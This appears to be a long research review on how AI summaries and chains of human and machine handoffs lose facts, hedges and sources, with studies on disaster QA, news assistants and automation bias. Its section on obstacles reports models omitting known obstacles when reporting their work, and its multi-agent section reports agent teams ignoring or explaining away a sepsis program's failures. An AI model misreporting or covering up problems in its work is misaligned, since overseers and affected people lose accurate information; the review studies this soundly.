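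SmartBook, an earlier tool for writing situation reports that was tested in the same study, lost far more of the source material. It groups documents by topic and discards groups that contain only two. On the humanitarian documents it formed many such pairs, which led to the "exclusion of a substantial portion of the corpus". In a citation check of 150 sampled claims, 84 percent still had full or partial support, compared with 82 percent for the new system, according to the study's table. Five humanitarian experts who compared the reports gave SmartBook good marks for ease of use, which Decostanzi and colleagues attribute to its shorter and simpler reports. The study does not count the facts that either system left out.

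To count omissions, testers need a list of what the text should have contained. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 3,000 questions about eight types of disaster, of which 2,000 were multiple-choice and 1,000 needed a written answer. For 200 of the written questions, experts split each reference answer into single facts, 4.4 on average. People then checked which of these facts each model's answer contained. An answer's score was the share of the required facts it contained.

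Each model answered under three conditions: with no document, with a passage that contains the answer, and with that passage shuffled among four plausible ones that lack it. The third condition imitates a search tool that returns five passages, only one of which is useful.

| Model | No document | Right passage plus four others | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
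| Gemini-3 Pro | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 83.7% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |

When given the right passage, the best models left out 3.5 to 5.4 percent of the required facts. Adding irrelevant passages raised the omission rate from 5.4 to 6.5 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 3.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini-3 Pro. Gemma-7B, a small model that an agency could run on its own computer, left out 30 percent. It did worse when given five passages, one of which contained the answer, than when given none.

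Chen and colleagues describe Gemini-3 Pro as the more stable of the two leading models, but their figures support this only for multiple-choice questions. On those, adding the irrelevant passages lowered Gemini-3 Pro's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 3. On written answers, which are much closer to what a situation report requires, Gemini-3 Pro dropped by 5 points and GPT-5.2 by only 1.1. GPT-5.2 chose the right option on 99.7 percent of multiple-choice questions when it had the right passage, so picking out a correct statement is evidently easier for it than including everything that matters.

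Because an answer needs several facts, losing 5 percent of facts can leave a much larger share of answers incomplete. If GPT-5.2 drops each required fact independently with a probability of 5.4 percent, about 22 percent of answers that need 4.4 facts will lack at least one. The true share will be lower if the omissions cluster in a few answers. When Chen and colleagues were building the benchmark, they had a language model draft answers from the passages before people rewrote them, and about 20 to 25 percent of those drafts also had incomplete coverage.

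GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a correct general account of events but left out important figures, such as the number of casualties. An official deciding how many ambulances to send needs that number more than the general account.

Older automatic scores can rank the models in the wrong order. ROUGE-L measures how much of a text's wording matches a reference answer. When given the right passage, Gemma-7B scored 0.47 and GPT-5.2 only 0.29, although GPT-5.2 included more of the facts. A buyer who compares summarising tools by word overlap might choose the one that omits more.

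DisastQA is still an easier test than a real emergency. GPT-5.2 supplied 87 percent of the required facts without any document, so many of the questions must concern general knowledge about disasters. In a real emergency, a model also needs facts that cannot be in its training data, such as a man's phone call at 21:40 about water on a dam. The facts for each DisastQA question come from a single passage, while a situation report has to combine dozens. Performance fell as questions required more facts. Qwen-3-8B went from 94.2 percent on questions with one or two required facts to 87.5 percent on those with eight or more, although the benchmark has only 26 questions in the second group.

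Fact coverage also doesn't measure what the model adds, so an answer with every required fact and an invented second caller would score 100 percent. Citation precision and recall have the opposite weakness, so a buyer would want all three measures for the same text. Decostanzi and colleagues counted unsupported claims but not missing facts, while Chen and colleagues' main score does the reverse.

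These measures do not reliably catch lost qualifiers. If a page reads "Dam leaking" and cites a log entry that reads "unconfirmed, one caller", one marker might see full support and another only partial support. A check against a list of required facts catches the missing "unconfirmed" only if the experts included it in the list. Neither study gives a separate rate for lost qualifiers, which is a serious gap.

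### Plausibility labels for earthquake posts

A machine can also add its own qualifiers. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a system that labels X posts about earthquakes by plausibility. The system first sorts each post into categories such as infrastructure damage or people affected. It then gives the post to gemma-2-9b-it, a small Google model, together with an impact summary from PAGER, the US Geological Survey's rapid earthquake assessment system, and the strength of shaking at the place in question.

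The model rates the plausibility of each post's claim from 1 to 5 and its confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system runs the prompt three times, with more randomness each time, and averages the ratings. It then sorts the posts into four groups, using cutoffs of 3 for plausibility and 50 for confidence, and writes a report on each group. Staff could use the plausible claims with high confidence for a quick briefing and send someone to check the plausible claims with low confidence, such as an early report of damage to a bridge.

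The researchers applied this to six earthquakes between 2014 and 2021. They describe a collection of over 200,000 posts, though the results table covers 28,681. They measured how widely the labels varied, not whether they were right. Their measure was entropy, which is zero if every post gets the same score and 2.32 bits if the posts are spread evenly over the five levels. For plausibility, entropy ranged from 0.89 bits for Haiti in 2021 to 1.82 for Napa, California, in 2014. This shows that the model gives different posts different labels, but a model that assigned labels at random would score higher, at close to 2.32 bits. Similarly, the four groups often produce different reports, but this does not show that the division is useful.

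The confidence scores look weak. They ranged from about 20 to 100, but a large share were exactly 100, and Douglas and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are. In this design, overconfidence moves doubtful claims from the group that staff would check to the group they would use for briefings.

Averaging also hides disagreement between runs. If the three runs rate a claim 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, the same as if they had all answered 3. The researchers argue that such disagreement may reflect real ambiguity in a post, so the spread is worth keeping, but the final plausibility score omits it.

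A true report of a rare event can look implausible. During the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, one high-rise collapsed in Bangkok, which was far from the epicentre and had little other structural damage. Douglas and colleagues say their system might have marked this collapse as implausible. The reverse error is also possible, since a false rumour of a collapsed bridge would fit the estimates for a badly shaken town.

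"Unconfirmed, one caller" is part of the record of where a claim came from and whether it has been checked. A label of "plausible, 100 percent confident" is only a model's assessment. If the label replaces the original wording on the way to a briefing, the decision-maker sees the model's rating but not who reported the claim or whether anyone has checked it.

### Untraceable sources in answers about the news

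In all of these tests, the researchers supplied the documents. A corporate analyst who asks an AI assistant about unrest near a supplier's factory also relies on it to choose the sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), is closer to this use. Journalists from the participating broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

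EBU (2025) reported that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) affected 31 percent, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20 percent. These two figures add up to 51 percent, 6 points above the 45 percent total, so at least 6 percent of the answers had both. Including minor faults, 81 percent of answers had some problem, according to the security association ASIS International.

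The full report by the EBU and BBC found that sourcing was the most common cause of significant issues overall. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, while every other assistant had them in fewer than 25 percent. An average across assistants is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for any one of them.

Some of these faults could contribute to circular reporting. The companion toolkit by EBU and BBC lists invented sources and links, sources that a reader cannot easily reach, and wrong attribution of secondary or syndicated content. Many outlets publish the same syndicated story from one agency, so if an assistant credits it to three newspapers, an analyst may count it as three separate reports. The answers also sometimes presented opinion as fact, which is similar to losing a qualifier because words such as "this columnist believes" are left out.

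Journalists are well placed to judge what their own coverage said, but they are not neutral. Broadcasters lose readers and credibility when an assistant garbles their work, and DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to act. These interests may have made the journalists strict when they marked attribution, but are less likely to explain the invented details.

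On questions about BBC news, the share of the assistants' answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37 percent in the joint study later that year, according to ASIS International. The EBU and its members were looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but the 2025 figures still appear to be the latest. The products tested are now more than a year old, so a risk team cannot assume that 45 percent is the current rate.

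### AI agents as threat intelligence analysts

Tests of models for cyber threat intelligence have often used multiple-choice questions, such as which of four groups was behind an attack. Real analysts are not given a list of answers, and their evidence is often incomplete. In a more realistic test, described in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) built a team of AI agents as a weekend project to work as intelligence analysts. The agents were to use structured analytical techniques, which make analysts set out their reasoning to limit bias and mental shortcuts. Automating these techniques is attractive because applying them properly requires a group of trained people and takes a long time.

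Dimyanoglu's answer to the title's question was "Apparently not." The test was a weekend project, so it doesn't establish an error rate, and a better design might have done better. Even then, structured techniques would offer little protection against an agent that fabricated evidence. Many of them compare competing explanations against the available evidence. At the dam, the explanations might be a leak, an outlet test and spray. If the outlet test is the true explanation but an agent invents a message from the operator denying that any test is under way, the method will reject the true explanation even when it is applied correctly.

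If an analyst believes the invented message, it shifts the odds as much as a genuine one would. A structured table of evidence may make the invention harder to spot, because its row looks like all the others.

### From error rates to decisions

Decostanzi and colleagues classed 3 percent of citations as hallucinations, while 20 percent of news answers had major accuracy problems. Much of the difference may arise because the first figure counts citations and the second counts answers. The humanitarian answers had nearly nine citations each, so if the hallucinations fall at random, about 23 percent of answers will contain at least one. The two sets of tools may therefore be about equally prone to serious errors, although the definitions differ too much to be sure. Vendors can choose the unit that makes their tools look better, such as 97 percent accuracy per citation instead of 77 percent per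 answer.

Even with the same unit, pages with equal scores can carry very different risks. Suppose two pages each contain 19 of the 20 facts that an expert listed for the dam, so both score 95 percent, but one omits the time of the duty officer's shift change and the other omits the outlet test. To predict the harm, a tester would have to know which facts are decisive, and that depends on the choice the county executive faces. The outlet test matters to a decision about evacuation but hardly at all to one about overtime.

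Tests without readers also count obvious and convincing errors equally. An analyst would immediately reject a river level of 310 metres, but might accept a false "engineer on site" without checking. A tool's error rate therefore overstates the danger if most of its errors are absurd, while even a low rate may be too high if most are plausible. Citations may prompt readers to check a claim or simply reassure them that somebody could, and only experiments with people can show which happens more often.

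### Different answers on different runs

Chen and colleagues switched off the randomness in the models' word choice to make the comparison fair, so their scores don't measure how much an answer varies from one run to the next. That variation matters to a county that puts its situation report through the same tool every hour.

If a tool gets a particular fact right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a county that issues five reports in a night has only about an 86 percent chance of getting that fact right in all five. An agency that tries the tool once before buying it will probably see a correct report. An error that appears in only some reports can be easier to catch than one that repeats in all of them, because conflicting reports about the engineer give staff a reason to phone.

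### Obstacles that models do not mention

An agent may have to find and open documents before summarising them, and its report can also omit problems it met on the way. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, released in November 2026, often find and open documents themselves. Both did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but the safety overview reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the release (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

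OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models deliver better results on demanding tasks. A more capable model is not necessarily more candid, so a buyer who replaces GPT-6 Astra with its successor may get better summaries but fewer warnings about what those summaries leave out.

OpenAI treats this as a matter of honesty as well as competence. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, has a section titled "Blocker Deception". The model's motive makes no difference to the reader of a situation report, because the report looks complete either way.

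Suppose an emergency manager tells an agent to summarise twelve field reports from the valley below the dam, and one file will not open. The agent summarises the other eleven accurately and does not mention the twelfth. Citation precision and recall can both be 100 percent, because every sentence has a good source. Fact coverage can also be 100 percent if the tester lists the required facts using only the files that opened. The humanitarian system's habit of admitting a gap and then guessing was also a problem, but it left a trace in the text. Here, only readers who know there should be twelve reports can notice that something is wrong.

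## Experiments on repeated handoffs

To study what happens when a summary is summarised again, researchers use a transmission chain, in which each participant passes on the text received from the one before. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) traces the design to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who introduced it in 1932. In Bartlett's version, called serial reproduction, one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that account and did the same, and so on.

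Researchers keep every version of the message, so they can find the handoff at which a fact was lost or a false claim was added. But the experiments lack much of what protects a real decision chain. In most of them, participants can't call the source to check, and nobody is harmed if the message is wrong.

### People passing on news of a risk

Moussaid, Brighton and Gaissmaier, in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), had people pass messages about a risk from one to the next. The messages gradually lost their content, while people's sense of the risk spread and grew. A likely reason, described in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, is that people tend to pass on what fits their existing view of a risk and neglect the rest. This can strengthen a group's view even when the original information supported the opposite one. As the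 paper's title states, acute stress reduced this amplification, so a tense operations centre is not necessarily worse in this respect than a calm one.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 chains of eight people. Half of the chains dealt with nuclear power, which people dread, and half with food additives, which worry them less. The first person in each chain read four articles, totaling about 1,500 words, that balanced dangers against benefits, then wrote a message for the next person. At each handoff, a statement had a 35 to 37 percent chance of disappearing and a 43 to 46 percent chance of being distorted. Messages about nuclear power became more negative along the chain, while those about food additives showed no reliable trend. People who already knew the topic well passed on less negative messages.

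At the sixth position each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message, and in the other, only the message. Reading the articles cut the distortion rate from 61 to 20 percent. It did not restore the original balance of the nuclear messages, and the two branches did not reliably differ in negativity, though with only seven nuclear chains the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Even so, a briefer who goes back to the dam log might correct "engineer on site" but still write an alarming slide, having already formed a view of the story from the analyst's page.

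The participants were mostly young people around two universities, writing freely for a chance to win a £20 voucher. Analysts work under rules about sources and wording, so they probably distort information less than these participants did.

### Translation out of English and back

Language models allow much longer chains. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back for up to 100 rounds. They took 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles from 2024. To score a version, they split it into single facts and had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, calculate the share that the original supports. Like other measures of faithfulness, this score does not count omissions.

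Facts lasted much longer when text was translated through French than through Thai. On the news articles, the score fell 4.5 times as steeply through Thai as through French with Meta's Llama and more than five times as steeply with Mistral, both small models. German and Dutch did about as well as French, and Chinese fell between French and Thai. The researchers suggest that this is because the models were trained on less text in some languages. They report the losses as average gradients, which reach 0.038 for Thai on the news articles. This cannot be the loss per round, because the score would then reach zero by round 27. The ratios between languages are therefore more useful than the gradients themselves.

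One news story went through Thai with Llama as follows:

| Round | What happened | The money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A lorry driver's load of slabs fell off at a bend and wrote off a passing car | The driver got a fine; the car was worth £50,000 |
| 2 | One stone slab fell off the lorry and damaged a passing car | The driver got a fine; the car was worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A large rock came off a bus and forced cars off the road | The bus got a $50,000 fine |
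| 50 | A large rock hit a bus and caused an explosion | The bus got $50,000 in compensation |
| 100 | A large rock hit a small car and caused an explosion | The car got $50,000 in compensation |

The changes in round 2 are small enough that most readers would accept them. By round 10, the car's value is reported as the fine, and by round 50, the vehicle at fault is reported as the victim. The number 50,000 remains through all 100 rounds but refers to three different things. A checker who finds the same number in the source and the summary therefore hasn't confirmed that the claim containing it is correct.

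Mixing models did not cancel out their mistakes. A chain that picked Llama or Mistral at random for each translation did worse than either model alone when translating through French. Through Thai, it did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone. When each round passed through both French and Thai, the original text supported only 6.3 percent of the facts in the output by round 10. The figure was 5.4 percent with Chinese and German added, but the difference may come from the extra translations rather than the extra languages, since ten rounds took 50 translations instead of 30. Adding a third, slightly larger model to the French and Thai circuit raised the score at round 10 to 7.5 percent.

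Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, slowed the loss. With the temperature near zero, the score on 30 news articles translated through French fell in the first two rounds and then held steady. At the highest temperature tested, it kept falling. A stricter prompt also preserved more facts than a simple one. Accuracy also fell steadily when the models rephrased articles in English without translating them.

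The experiment used small models from 2024, which are far behind those that agencies can buy now. Translation also differs from summarising, because a translator tries to keep every sentence while a summariser has to leave most of them out. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate the rate at which a current tool would lose facts from the dam log. However, the lorry story changed through small edits that each looked harmless, and that pattern does carry over.

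### Attractors

Repeated rewriting can also pull different texts towards the same result, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. They ran chains of 50 handoffs from 20 human-written texts, using several models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each version was, and fitted a straight line for each property:

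value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If the slope s is close to zero, texts end up in nearly the same place wherever they began, and the attractor is strong. The attractor lies where the start and end values are equal, at I / (1 − s). For example, if I is 3.6 and s is 0.1, the attractor is 4. A text that starts at 2 ends at 3.8, and one that starts at 8 ends at 4.4.

Open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than tightly worded ones, and toxicity had stronger attractors than length. The texts at the end of a chain often differed markedly from those after one handoff, so a buyer who tries a summarising tool once will not see the effects of repeated use.

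Some kinds of content also survive better than others. Perez and colleagues cite an experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) in which machine chains had much the same biases as human ones. They tended to keep negative information over positive, and favoured threats, social information and gender stereotypes. If summarising tools have the same biases, a model condensing the dam log is more likely to keep the leak than the routine outlet test that might explain it.

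### How qualifiers disappear

Repeated handoffs also move texts toward a common level of certainty. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 handoffs with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. Each agent received the previous agent's text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next. The ten starting texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners, in tones from very tentative to absolutely certain. On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, they began between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. Tentative texts gained up to 1.8 points, and the most assertive ones lost up to 2.6.

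The researchers also relayed a 195-word news article about library repairs that contained 26 facts, quotes and qualifiers. On average, 8.8 of these remained after 100 handoffs, and most of the loss came in the first 20. The city's name always survived. Half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one handoff, and half of the quotes and percentages were gone within three. A final instruction to write for a human reader restored almost nothing.

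Losing a hedge does less harm when the claim it qualified disappears too. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that assertions often remained after their hedges were lost, but the items they classed as claims disappeared as quickly as the hedges did. Some hedges must therefore have disappeared along with the whole statement.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by comparing single sentences before and after a rewrite that should preserve their meaning. In one example, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and the model's rewrite stated it as the explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40 percent after five. Four of the five models lowered certainty in fewer than 15 percent of sentences throughout. In sentences from scientific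 papers, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite.

The researchers used a language model to judge which version sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the consensus of 129 human readers better than the average reader's did, though the readers agreed only weakly with one another. The rates were lower for whole documents, at 2 to 5 percent for radiology reports and 15 to 25 percent for scientific abstracts, but the researchers had checked the whole-document version of the judge less thoroughly.

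Larger models still distorted certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27 percent of radiology sentences, compared with 29 percent for the much smaller Haiku. When instructed to preserve the meaning, avoid invention and keep the certainty unchanged, models still altered about 40 percent of scientific sentences, although increases and decreases then roughly balanced. Turning off randomness, which had protected facts in the translation chains, increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent. An agency that chooses its settings to protect names and numbers could therefore lose more qualifiers.

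The two studies differ on confident text. It lost assertiveness in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, while most of Belem and colleagues' models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. This difference matters little for an emergency log, where few entries are worded as confidently as the most extreme sweetener text, with its "mathematical fact". Log entries such as "unconfirmed, one caller" are tentative, and both studies found that tentative statements tend to become firmer.

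### The last handoff, to a person

In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, agents relayed emotional posts about changing jobs. After 100 handoffs, 96 percent of the anxious posts still read as anxious. After one further instruction to share the text with a human reader, only 27 percent read as anxious and 55 percent read as hopeful. If the same happened to a warning, it would lose its urgency just before reaching the person who had to act. However, the experiment did not include hazard reports, which are very different from posts about changing jobs.

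For each kind of text, about 200 people then read either the originals or the relayed versions. On four factual questions about the library article, readers of the original answered 81 percent correctly, compared with 42 percent for readers of the relayed version. Only 1 percent of the second group could identify the councilman who had voted against the project. Losing this kind of detail is worrying in intelligence work, where a minister may need to know who disagreed and why. Readers noticed that the relayed article told them less, but they rated the relayed sweetener texts as more credible and more appropriately confident than the originals.

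### Errors passing between AI agents

The agents in a relay only rewrite what they receive, whereas an analyst also adds evidence. Liu's puzzle chains come closer to an analyst's work, because every agent played its own game before writing its note. The two strongest models carried a correct fact into the next note in 87 and 89 percent of cases, and a wrong one in 49 and 60 percent. The next note corrected some of the other wrong facts and left out a quarter to a third of all wrong facts.

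If those rates held over four handoffs, 57 to 63 percent of correct facts would survive in every note, but only 6 to 13 percent of wrong ones. The error-survival model gives a higher survival rate for false claims because it removes them only when a checker finds them, while in these chains many were simply left out. A briefer has no fresh evidence, so wrong facts may not drop out faster than correct ones in a briefing.

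A fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 or 15 percent of the time, and the strongest models' notes levelled off at about half of the facts, although there was room for all of them. A new agent with the complete record did about as well as one that had played every game, so the agents themselves were not the problem. When the full record was not available, longer notes helped. On the ten puzzles where one model had lost the most, raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters raised its average score from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5, but raising it to 3,000 brought no further gain. An outgoing shift that cannot hand over its whole log would probably do better to write a full page than a few lines.

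Dividing a task among agents can also leave nobody checking the whole result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave software tasks either to one agent or to a manager agent with eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

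With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A buyer therefore cannot use a model's general ability or its record on another task to predict how a team will behave.

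The transcripts suggest why the sepsis teams did worse. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data and less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

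Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any other agent's work. These agents were writing software and consulting proposals, so the size of the gap does not transfer to reports. But dividing the work could cause the same problem there. If one agent summarises the dam log, another adds the river level and a third writes the slide, each may do its part well without checking whether anyone has seen the leak.

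### People and models compared

People probably lose more detail than models. At the rate of loss in Jagiello and Hills' human chains, about a quarter of the original statements would remain after three handoffs, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents still had a third of the marked items after 100 handoffs. The comparison is rough because the people could write whatever they liked, but the agents were told to share the important parts of a short article.

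The evidence that people exaggerate threats is also clearer than the evidence that machines do. Alarm grew along both sets of human chains, at least about topics that people dread. The evidence on machines is mixed, since Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains favoured threatening content while Ghafouri and Ferrara's muted strong emotion. Both effects can occur in the same text, because a summary may still mention a danger but describe it less urgently.

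People seem to preserve qualifiers better than models do. Belem and colleagues used their judge on human-written news versions of the same scientific findings and found a change of certainty in 24 percent of them, compared with 44 to 75 percent when models rewrote the findings as news. This is not a controlled comparison, because the human writers had other aims and more context. It also covers only a single rewrite, and Belem and colleagues call for an experiment in which people rewrite text repeatedly, as their models did.

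Chains of people and chains of models can also be loosely compared on learning. Liu reports that Tessler and colleagues (2021) had people play unfamiliar video games and leave a message for the next player. These human chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts, while Liu's chains of models fell well behind a single agent with a full memory. But Liu changed the layout of each puzzle between games, so a player could not just pass on a route.

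None of these experiments alternates people and models in one chain, as an operations centre does when an analyst edits a page written by a model. Ghafouri and Ferrara leave such mixed chains to future work. The results for people and models cannot simply be added together, because each may correct or worsen the other's errors. For example, a person might restore a missing qualifier, or might make a summary more alarming when a model has already made it too certain.

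### Long experiments and short chains

A real decision chain may have only three to six handoffs, so the first few matter more in practice than where a text ends up after 100. Hedges and quotes largely disappeared within three handoffs in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, and scientific sentences changed in certainty at the first rewrite in Belem and colleagues' study. Changes this early could easily affect what the county executive reads. A distortion as large as the exploding bus is less of a concern, because the story was still about a lorry and a slab after two rounds through Thai.

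The early levelling off in some experiments may not occur in practice. Most artificial chains repeat one instruction, so each step leaves less for the next to remove. In the dam case, the model, the analyst and the briefer have different jobs, so each can remove something that the previous one kept.

Access to sources reduces the damage from handoffs. Distortion fell by about two thirds when one person in a human chain reread the original articles, and most of the strongest models' loss on their hardest puzzles disappeared when the writer had the full record. Handoffs therefore probably do less damage in offices where people open the log than in experiments without such access. Those experiments more closely match offices where the log is available but nobody has time to open it.

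## Experiments on people who rely on machine output

The log protects a decision chain only if someone opens it and notices the error. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, first with simulated cockpits and more recently with language models. They divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something the machine did not flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by copying "engineer on site" from the page, and an error of omission by never asking about an outlet test because none appears there.

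### Simulated flights

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. According to the abstract, people without the computer did better. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The experiment in the report had 80 students, the same number that Aviation Today (2000) gives for the published study.

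Each student flew eight short flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. The student had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

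Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the correct reading was on the same screen. (Skitka also writes that they got 65 percent of the unannounced events right, but the report's totals add up only if they missed 2.44.)

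Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other twelve. The claim in the abstract therefore seems to refer to the events where the aid failed. Whether the overall gain justifies the losses on those events depends on how much the failures matter to the decision.

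The students underrated the aid. On average they thought it gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. People can therefore leave the checking to a tool even when they know it makes mistakes.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments of this kind and explained the results through attention. People doing several tasks at once give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. In the simulator, the joystick drew attention away from the gauges, as the telephone draws it away from the log in an operations centre. The review found this complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Alberdi (2009) adds that the word "over-reliance"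 can mislead, because people err with computer support for several different reasons and training addresses only some of them. For example, a briefer with four minutes may distrust the page but have no time to open the log.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as extensively tested or as still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether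 it was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in 20 percent of cases. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by arguing that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while people who know more recognise its limits. Only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there are few people at the upper end of the scale.

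Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so these figures measure how much participants relied on the machine, not whether they relied on it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. On the easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8 percent of cases and the public in 18 percent. The paper's main figures, 3.9 and 9 percent, are lower because they are shares of all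 trials, including those with correct advice. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

West Point's training may explain the difference, but so could prior skill or the timing of the surveys. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and the public only 52 percent. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The surveys took place in 2022 and 2025, and AI tools became far more common in between. Kahn and colleagues could not test for errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

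### Planted errors in language-model text

A situation report contains dozens of claims to check, rather than the single claim in an aircraft task. Doctors who edit machine-written drafts are in a similar position to analysts, and much of the best evidence on language-model text comes from medicine.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the doctors missed each error. Epocrates gives the range as 13 to 15, so 25 to 35 percent of the doctors dealt with any given error, close to the 30 percent catch rate in the error-survival model. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical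 Economics, yet 75 percent considered the drafts safe.

Doctors with much more training in AI also made mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The loss may have been larger among doctors who read the faulty advice, since only about 70 percent consulted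 the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it did not measure how much worse the planted errors made doctors perform than they would have unaided. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the good advice the second group received.

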